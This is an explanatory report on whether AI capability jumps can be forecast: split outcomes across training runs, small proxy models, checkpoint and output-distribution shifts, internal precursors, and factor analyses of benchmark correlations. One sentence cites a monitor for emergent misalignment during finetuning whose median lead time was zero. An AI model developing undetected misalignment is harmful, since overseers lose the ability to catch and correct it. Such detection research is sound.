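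With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near 0% because they didn't give answers in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero while the other scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B already did so at 10%. (The main text gives 80 runs per mix for this model too, while an appendix gives 20.)

For the 0.5B model at the 10% mix, the dip test rejected a single peak in the distribution of MMLU loss across runs (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text had only one peak, so the split was specific to the task. At the 5% mix, MMLU loss also showed separate groups among runs whose accuracy was near zero. This is the closest the experiment comes to finding a signal that appears before accuracy changes, but it doesn't test whether the groups predict anything about later runs.

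Replacing the last layers is a much smaller change than pretraining a model again. All 80 runs inherited the same knowledge in the remaining layers, and much of the difference between them was whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. The result shows that two peaks can occur in a real language model, but not how often they occur when a developer trains one from scratch.

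### How much warning two peaks could give

The signal appears in smaller models than the capability does, so it gives advance warning only if a developer trains many small models before a large one. This can take a lot of compute. The addition experiment used about 2,800 runs across 14 combinations of depth and width, and each run took up to six hours on one GPU. Fewer runs could miss the signal. If 5% of runs succeed, a set of ten runs will contain no successes 60% of the time, and an evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

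The appearance of two groups was also abrupt. Two-layer models had no successful group from which to predict the one at three layers. On the counting task, one-layer models of every width scored almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but all failed at the longer test length. Watching the distribution is therefore useful because it reveals a change in a smaller and cheaper model, but that change still comes as a surprise.

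Most benchmark averages also show no such split. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) examined ten runs at each of the five Pythia sizes that Baherwani and colleagues used. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, and the only two outliers were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked. The runs agreed less on individual questions. Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging could explain why the two studies differ. If a run had an independent 50% chance of learning each of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of the average score between runs would be only 1.6 percentage points. Two peaks are therefore more likely to appear in scores for a single skill than in scores for a broad benchmark.

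The outcomes are still partly predictable. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared independent runs of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Runs tended to improve on the same problems, and a single existing checkpoint from a different family predicted a new run's gains better than any signal from the base model. This held for all 8 held-out runs on one base model and 9 of 10 on another. The typical correlation between two such checkpoints was moderate, at 0.50 and 0.33 respectively.

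Developers rarely train a frontier model twice, and smaller projects also repeat few runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, whose average scores differed by about 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 on another. This suggests that typical variation is small, but if one run in ten turned out completely differently, there would be a 73% chance of seeing no such run among three.

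### Small proxy models

A developer can train small models on the planned recipe to help predict how a large one will behave. The small models' accuracy is often a poor predictor. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that on the HellaSwag and COPA tasks, small models scored no better than random guessing, yet their losses correlated strongly with those of large models.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used models trained on 25 different datasets to test how often the dataset that produced the better of two 150-million-parameter models also produced the better of two 1-billion-parameter models. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, this was true for 51% of dataset pairs when the models were scored by exact match, which is close to chance. It was true for 90% when the same models were scored by the probability they gave to the correct answer.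 On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the same change in scoring raised the figure from 68% to 95%.

A finer measure on small models can therefore be an early indicator of larger models' headline scores, as PassUntil also was for success rates. But Heineman and colleagues didn't test whether such a measure can predict when an ability will appear, which is harder than ranking two datasets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method by Snell and colleagues for making this prediction. They finetune smaller models, which shifts the point at which the ability emerges, and fit a law to the shift.

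A small model can also fail because its developer tuned it badly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried to predict the loss of larger models from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no trend when they tried 4 combinations of training settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A small model that seems to lack an ability may therefore have had the wrong learning rate. Even a good forecast of loss leaves the ability uncertain. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) adds that researchers can't tell whether results from small models carry over to larger ones without training a larger model.

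### Successive checkpoints

Checkpoints from one run require no extra training, and their scores fluctuate. Heineman and colleagues found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. They also trained 20 models of this size, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. The fluctuation at the end of a single run correlated closely with the variation between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

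*What Broke & Why* (2026) nevertheless warns against using the fluctuation across a run's last checkpoints in place of the spread between independent runs. It calculates that confirming a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning takes about 100 seeds for each version of the recipe, and confirming a 5-point gain takes 16. Only the spread between independent runs should be used in this calculation, according to the paper. This is compatible with a high correlation between the two, which means that the fluctuation identifies which benchmarks are noisy but doesn't make the two spreads equal. The fluctuation also can't reveal a second peak, because a run that never learned a skill will usually fail at all of its last checkpoints.

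Checkpoint scores can show when a change happens within a run. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and uses change-point detection to find when the gap shifts. Its checkpoints run from step 100 to step 30,800 and become sparser later in training, so the timing of late changes is less precise.

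### Shifts in the output distribution

An evaluator can measure how much a model's output changes during training without deciding which answers are correct. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from physics to do this. For each point in training, the method pools the output probabilities of the L checkpoints before it and, separately, of the L after it. It then calculates how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a sampled text came from, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For example, if a model answers "yes" 90% of the time before the point and 10% after it, the score is 0.64. A peak in this score marks a possible transition.

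Because the method is so general, a peak need not involve any ability. When Arnold and colleagues gave models a bare number as the prompt, all the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer stores numbers up to 2020 as one token and those from 2021 on as two. During Pythia's training, short prompts produced clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. In each case, a single checkpoint behaved oddly and the next was almost back to normal.

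Pooling more checkpoints suppresses such outliers but delays detection. With L = 6 and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the evaluator can't calculate a change's score until about 5,500 steps after it happens. Arnold and colleagues didn't compare the timing of the peaks with any benchmark. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, several statistics of the output words shift together at the transition, which helps confirm that something changed but doesn't predict it.

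### A precursor inside the model

The best-tested early sign of a capability is a change inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seed and tracked induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token. The ability appeared a median of 975 steps after that head formed, about 15% of the total time it took to appear. A rule based on the training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when induction appeared, but it gave only 50 steps of notice. Early gains in induction, before its sudden rise, did not predict when that rise would happen.

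The forecast rule's predicted interval also contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. However, in a language where looking at the previous token was useful even without induction, the previous-token head formed in all ten runs where induction could never develop, so the rule gave a false alarm in each. Requiring a small gain in behaviour at the same time eliminated these false alarms.

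Signals that don't depend on a known mechanism have a weaker record. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) proposes a measure of the loss landscape as an early signal of grokking, in which a model generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. At low learning rates, this measure rises within the first 3–5% of training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tested a different general-purpose probe, which at first gave 34,200 steps of warning on grokking. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to detect mainly the experimenters' changes to training. The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* had a median lead time of zero.

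None of these studies shows a signal that appears before a public benchmark score changes on a frontier model. The induction forecast comes from one author's experiments on very small models, and the event it predicted was measured by a copying test. To repeat this for a more worrying ability, a developer would first have to find that ability's precursor, then count false alarms by training some models in which the ability can't develop.

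## How benchmark scores move together

Anyone can compare published scores on different benchmarks, while few outsiders can train a model many times or search inside it for a precursor. An evaluator has to know how the scores usually correlate, and how much of that pattern comes from the method of analysis, to recognise a break in it.

### From a table of scores to a correlation matrix

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst standardizes each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation between two benchmarks is the average product of their standardized scores. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Five benchmarks form ten pairs, and the correlation matrix arranges their correlations in a five-by-five grid with 1s on the diagonal.

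This is Pearson's correlation. Spearman's version uses ranks instead of scores, so it equals 1 whenever two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The two correlations can differ a lot. Suppose four models score 12%, 88%, 99% and 100% on an easy benchmark and 0%, 1%, 12% and 88% on a hard one. Spearman's correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson's is only 0.47 because the easy benchmark mainly separates the weakest model from the rest and the hard one mainly separates the strongest.

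### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the combinations of benchmarks along which models differ most:

1. Find the weighted sum of standardized scores that varies most between models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This is the first component.
2. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first, find the one that varies most. This is the second component.
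3. Continue until there are as many components as benchmarks.

The variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. They add up to the number of benchmarks, because each standardized benchmark has a variance of 1.

If every pair of five benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component weights the benchmarks equally and has a variance of 1 + 4r. The other four components each have a variance of 1 − r.

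| Correlation between every pair | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first component | 1 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Variance of each of the other four | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First component's share of the total | 20% | 60% | 84% |
| Effective dimensionality | 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The last row condenses all the variances into one number. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculate effective dimensionality with a formula called the participation ratio:

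effective dimensionality = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

At r = 0.8 this is 5² / (4.2² + 4 × 0.2²) = 25 / 17.8, or about 1.4. The result is 1 when one component accounts for all the variance, and it equals the number of benchmarks when all components account for equal shares.

### Factor analysis

PCA describes the scores without explaining how they came about. Factor analysis assumes an explanation, which with a single factor is:

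standardized score = loading × factor + specific part

The factor is an unobserved quantity that affects every benchmark, and a benchmark's loading is the strength of that effect. The specific part is whatever affects only that benchmark, such as its answer format or errors in its answer key. If the specific parts are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, and the square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains.

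Principal axis factoring is a common way to estimate the loadings. It replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimates of how much variance each benchmark shares with the others. It then extracts components from the altered matrix, uses them to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

In the five-benchmark example at r = 0.8, one factor with loadings of 0.89 reproduces all ten correlations exactly. This factor explains 80% of the variance, while the first principal component explains 84% because it also includes some of the variance specific to single benchmarks. At r = 0.5, one factor with loadings of 0.71 again reproduces all the correlations, and the factor explains 50% of the variance and the component 60%. Both sets of benchmarks therefore have one common factor, although their effective dimensionalities are 1.4 and 2.5. Effective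 dimensionality also counts variance specific to single benchmarks, so a value of 2.5 doesn't mean that models have two or three abilities.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that PCA amounts to a factor model with the benchmark-specific parts set to zero, so quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the estimates of ability. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied both PCA and factor analysis to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. For 13 of the models, they compared the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. The average of the factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.28 for the PCA scores. But a plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86, so this test favours factor analysis over PCA but gives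 no reason to prefer either to the mean.

### Evidence for a general factor

Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of human intelligence in 1904. Kearns reviews three early studies that found something similar in language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed HELM, a broad suite of language tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) extracted components from a few standard benchmarks to predict scores on more complex tasks.

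Newer studies include more recent models and harder tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a much smaller sample of 19 models, those with complete results on five benchmarks. Sha and Zhao analysed the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Kearns used that leaderboard's scores on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

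| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | Factor analysis | Three factors; the largest has 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tasks | Factor analysis | A general factor with 66% of the variance, plus a narrower one |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | PCA | First component about 80%; first three 97% |
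| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 BBH subtasks | Factor analysis | Five factors; the largest has 72% of the shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% of the variance |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks | PCA | First component 76%; effective dimensionality 1.7 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | PCA | First component 90% |

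The percentages aren't directly comparable, because PCA tends to give higher ones than factor analysis, and percentages of shared variance exclude the variance specific to single tests. Still, most of these studies found one dimension that explained much more variance than the others.

Ilić and Gignac expected several factors like those in theories of human ability, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but according to Kearns they couldn't get such a model to fit acceptably. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model also fit worse than social scientists usually accept, which they attributed to their small sample.

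Even a strong general factor explains some benchmarks better than others. In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a loading of 0.94, so the factor explains 89% of its variance. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, has a loading of 0.77, so the factor explains 59%.

### Why studies count different numbers of dimensions

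Estimates of the number of factors range from one to eight, partly because studies use different tests. If every pair of p benchmarks correlates at r, effective dimensionality is p / (1 + (p − 1)r²). At r = 0.5, it is 2.5 for five benchmarks and 3.7 for 44, even though a single factor produces all the correlations in both cases. Finer scores have a similar effect. When Sha and Zhao replaced the leaderboard's six benchmark scores with 43 subtask scores, effective dimensionality rose from 1.7 to 4.5, though the subtask scores covered only 188 models.

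Scoring models on single items raises effective dimensionality further, because a pass or fail is a coarse and noisy measure of ability. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has an effective dimensionality of 29 across 153 models. Sha and Zhao estimate that pass-or-fail scoring roughly doubles such figures. They also compared the results with a shuffled version that had no real pattern, and only eight of the original components were larger than the shuffled data would produce. When they split the models into random halves, the first component was similar in both halves, the second was borderline, and the rest were unstable. They therefore treat effective dimensionality as an upper limit.

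Researchers also use different rules to decide how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept components with eigenvalues above 1 and required them to cover 85% of the variance. In the five-benchmark example, an 85% threshold alone would keep two components at r = 0.8 and four at r = 0.5. Haznitrama and colleagues kept one factor using parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size. Kearns used the same procedure and kept five. Spurious factors in random data shrink as the sample grows, so a study of thousands of models can detect weaker real factors.

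Even with the number of factors fixed, an analyst can rotate them into new combinations that fit equally well. Rotations that give each task a few large loadings make factors easier to name, but they also divide a general factor among the others. The same scores can therefore support both eight named skills and a general factor. Maimon and colleagues say they chose eight to balance statistical support and interpretability, and don't claim it is the only correct number.

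The choice of models can change how strongly benchmarks correlate, even when the benchmarks stay the same. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and an independent specific part with a standard deviation of 1. In a mixed group of models whose general ability has a standard deviation of 2, any two benchmarks correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. In a group of more similar models whose general ability has a standard deviation of 1, they correlate at 0.5. If an evaluator narrowed the group in this way by dropping weak models, the effective dimensionality of five benchmarks would rise from 1.4 to 2.5, although no model had changed.

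The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard. In a subset of 188 well-known models, it was −0.64. They attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes, but the correlation within the subset stayed negative after they controlled for size, so how the subset was selected or how its models were trained may also matter.

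A large sample doesn't solve this problem if many of its models are near copies. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and had 591 left after they removed redundant ones.

### Item response theory and the ECI

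Correlations between two benchmarks require models that took both. Item response theory (IRT) can compare test-takers who answered different questions, because it estimates the difficulty of the questions at the same time as the ability of the test-takers. In its two-parameter form:

chance of a correct answer = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the slope determines how quickly that chance changes with ability. Other versions set a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for guessing, or replace the single ability with several, weighted differently for each item.

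The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is lower if its tasks vary more in difficulty. In the paper's fit, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 should score 50%. GPT-4 should score 26% if the slope is 1, but only 1.5% if the slope is 4. The same gap in capability can therefore produce a much larger gap in scores on one benchmark than on another.

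Models that took both of two benchmarks link those that took only one. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the first has a difficulty of 0:

1. Model X scores 73% on the first benchmark, so its capability is 1.
2. Model Y scores 88% on the first benchmark, so its capability is 2.
3. Y scores 27% on the second benchmark, one unit below the 50% point, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3.
4. Model Z scores 50% on the second benchmark, so its capability is 3.

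Z is two units ahead of X, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that Z would score 95% on the first benchmark. But the comparison depends entirely on Y. If leaked answers had raised Y's score on the first benchmark from 73% to 88%, Y's correct capability would be 1, the second benchmark's difficulty would be 2, and Z would be only one unit ahead of X. Testing more models on both benchmarks reduces the effect of such errors. It is also necessary for estimating the slopes, which this example took as given.

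*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates all the values together by least squares. It uses 1,324 scores, which cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, because shifting every capability and difficulty by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match also leaves them unchanged. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI uses the same method with a different scale.

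The estimates are weakest for new and very hard benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little indication of how much more capability a model would need to do well. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high. The paper also uses a single number to describe each model's capabilities for simplicity, while acknowledging that no single number can describe them fully.

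Krumdick and colleagues tested whether more dimensions help. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, and fitted an IRT model with one general ability that affects every item and further abilities that affect items to different degrees. Using a new model's answers to 16 items, the IRT model predicted the new model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, and it did better than a version with one dimension. The general ability is useful for prediction, but the further abilities capture something it does not. The main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but a preliminary check suggested the results also apply to them.

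### What could produce a general factor

A single underlying ability that helps with every task would make all benchmarks correlate, but so would several other arrangements.

Benchmarks that require overlapping skills can produce a general factor even if no general ability exists. For example, if there are 100 independent skills and each benchmark draws on a random 80 of them, two benchmarks share 64 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 64/80 = 0.8. With five such benchmarks, the first component explains 84% of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though a model's strength in one skill is unrelated to its strength in any other.

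Some benchmarks overlap. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, and it stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups of models they checked. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the leaderboard's effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Part of the general factor in a set of benchmarks like this comes from counting nearly the same measurement twice.

Model size might also explain why scores correlate. If larger models are better at both arithmetic and reading, the two will correlate across models even if neither skill helps with the other. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between BBH subtasks, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted. Size therefore seems to account for some of the correlation, but not most of it. However, parameter count is a rough measure of scale because it leaves out the amount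 of training data. A link with size also doesn't rule out a general ability, since larger models might do better because they have more of it.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is mostly a proxy for model size. In his own basic analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. When he included size and replaced the linear relationship between ability and score with a logistic one, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But the logistic version without size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%. The logistic relationship therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little further difference.

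Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and many open models descend from the same few base models, so different models may share strengths and weaknesses. If a model's training data contain leaked answers to several benchmarks, its scores on all of them would also rise. None of the studies in the table varied the training data while holding size and architecture fixed, so they can't show how much of the general factor comes from training data.

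### What a factor can establish

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies two of their conditions to benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

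MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects have an average correlation of 0.95 with one another, and mathematics and physics correlate at 0.99. The subject scores therefore give almost no information about a model beyond its overall level. Separate abilities could still exist if developers have so far improved them all together. They would show up only once some models improved in one subject and not in others.

A more practical check is to predict scores on tests left out of the analysis. Kearns left out each BBH subtask in turn, fitted the relationship on the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the highest 20%. His combined model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for PCA and 3.56 for model size alone, so using scores from other subtasks greatly reduced the error with either method. The combined model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was far from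 statistically significant (p = 0.64). Successful predictions show that a factor is useful, but they don't identify its cause, and Kearns says his model doesn't support causal conclusions.

A factor also can't represent an ability that the battery doesn't test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a visual pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but a model's position on the general factor may still be a poor guide to how well it solves such puzzles.

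## Whether the correlation structure has changed

When some models gain an ability that others lack, and a battery of benchmarks tests it, the correlations between benchmarks should change in up to three ways. Benchmarks that need the ability should correlate less with the rest, a second dimension should explain more of the variance in scores, and the general factor should rotate, meaning that its weights on the benchmarks shift.

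These effects can differ greatly in size. The five benchmarks in the earlier example all correlate at 0.8, with a variance of 4 for the general ability and 1 for each specific part. Now suppose a new skill appears that is unrelated to the general ability, has a variance of 5 across models, and affects scores on two of the benchmarks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two affected benchmarks | 0.8 | 0.9 |
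| Correlation between an affected and an unaffected benchmark | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| First component's share of the variance | 84% | 74% |
| Variance of the second component | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Effective dimensionality | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Rotation of the first component | | 1.3° |

The new skill varies more between models than the general ability does, yet the first component rotates by only about one degree. The correlations between affected and unaffected benchmarks change a lot, but an evaluator has to know which pairs to check to see this.

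### A rise and fall in published scores

David Krakauer looked for such a shift in real models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He used the published scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. To compare periods, he used the 22 models with scores on all of MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

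| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest while all developers were training larger models in much the same way, and weakened as they began to specialize. The last period starts with the first reasoning models. Adding GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark gives a similar fall between the two middle periods, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each.

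He also added the models one at a time in order of release and repeated the PCA at each step. With five benchmarks, the first component usually turned by 1 to 3 degrees, but it turned by 6.4 degrees when he added DeepSeek V3, a large open model from China. With four benchmarks, it never turned by more than 0.57 degrees. Using CUSUM, a test for a shift in the level of a series, he found breaks in early 2024 in both the first component's share of the variance (p = 0.004) and the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second (p < 0.001).

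### How strong the evidence is

Krakauer describes the statistical conclusions as provisional because the sample is small. In an appendix, he checks the components with Horn's parallel analysis:

1. Shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models separately, which removes any real correlation.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat this 10,000 times.
3. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled data. Do the same for the second, and so on.

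The first component passed in all seven analyses, and the second passed in none. Krakauer left out the last period because four models are too few. The first component's 64% share in that period corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.56 out of 4, which is also the 95th percentile for shuffled data with seven models. The threshold for four models should be higher, because chance correlations are larger in smaller samples, so the data from this period can't establish one factor, let alone two.

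The main text reports second eigenvalues above 1 for the first and last periods, and a common rule of thumb counts each of these as a second factor. These values seem too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, since the appendix gives correspondingly smaller values for the two middle periods. Correcting them reduces the first period's value from 1.24 to 0.83 and the last period's from 1.88 to 1.41.

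However, failing parallel analysis is only weak evidence against a second dimension. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so a large first eigenvalue leaves little for the second. For the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 4.50, so the second can't exceed 0.50, which is well below the threshold of 1.48. In six of Krakauer's seven analyses, no second component could have passed. The new skill in the five-benchmark example would also fail, however many models an evaluator tested, because its component has a variance of 0.82 and the threshold stays above 1.

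Fisher's test asks more directly whether two correlations differ. It first transforms each correlation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The difference between two transformed correlations has a standard error of √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of models. The mean correlations of the two middle periods, 0.90 and 0.73, transform to 1.47 and 0.93. Their difference is 0.54, with a standard error of 0.67, which gives a p-value of about 0.42. Comparing 0.90 with the last period's 0.43 gives a p-value of about 0.36. Treating an average of six correlations as a single correlation is crude, and averaging removes some noise. But all six come from the same few models, so one or two unusual models in a sample would affect them all.

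The CUSUM result's p-value isn't reliable, although the result looks much more significant. Each step adds one model to all the previous ones, so neighbouring values share nearly all their data. Even for a series of independent random numbers, the average of the first ten correlates at 0.95 with the average of the first eleven. The permutation test compares this slowly drifting series with shuffled versions that don't drift, so ordinary drift can look like a break. Krakauer notes the overlap. The shift was also small, with the first component's share peaking at 95.5% and ending at 93.3%.

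The 6.4-degree rotation mostly reflects the influence of one model. Krakauer removed each of the 19 models in turn from the full sample. Removing DeepSeek V3 alone turned the component by 5.6 degrees, and removing GPT-4 alone turned it by 3.4. The rotation also has little practical effect, because given the variances in the full sample, models' scores on the old and new components would correlate at more than 0.999.

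Another of his findings comes largely from arithmetic. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. But the first component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so each model's standardized residuals must add up to nearly zero, and a high residual on one benchmark means the others are low on average. With equal variances, the average correlation would be −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25 even without a trade-off.

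Individual pairs can still differ from that average. The most striking change was for MATH and GPQA Diamond, whose remaining correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this pair alone. With ten independent pairs, at least one would change this much by chance about a third of the time.

### Correlations that change without a new ability

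Even a statistically significant shift could have other causes.

Two benchmarks can correlate just because scores on both rise over time. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. If the two had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58. A longer period contains more of this trend, so its correlations tend to be higher. Krakauer argues that the trend can't explain the fall in correlations between the two middle periods, because models within a period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six. At about 34 points a year, MATH scores rose by about 37 points over the earlier period and 17 over the later one.

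Correlations also fall when the models in a sample become more alike, an effect called range restriction. If an evaluator selects models on one score, and its standard deviation shrinks to a fraction u of its former value, then a correlation of r becomes:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the spread of scores shrinks to 30% of its original size (u = 0.3), a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.53. If the spread shrinks to about half, the correlation falls to 0.73, the average in Krakauer's third period. The spread can shrink because models released within a few months of each other have less time to diverge, and because scores can differ little on a benchmark where most models score close to the maximum. Together, these effects could produce the whole decline from 0.90 to 0.73.

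Related models make a sample look larger than it is. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form only six independent groups. A correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.92 with 21 independent models, but −0.03 to 0.98 with six. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen 2.5-7B family alone. Models from different companies can also be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* found that Mistral's Miqu-70B is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B.

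Related models also tend to behave alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the answers of 105 models to prompts that ask for a single word, such as the name of a fruit. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the sample, 56 gave less common answers that most resembled those of a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

Missing scores can distort correlations too. Early models have no scores on benchmarks that didn't exist yet, and developers often stop reporting old benchmarks on new models. Krakauer's last period has at least a dozen models, but only four have scores on all four benchmarks. Developers may also prefer to publish good results. If they released two scores only for models whose combined result was above average, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.53 in normally distributed data. An evaluator who compared this with an earlier period of full reporting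 would see a large drop even if the true correlation hadn't changed.

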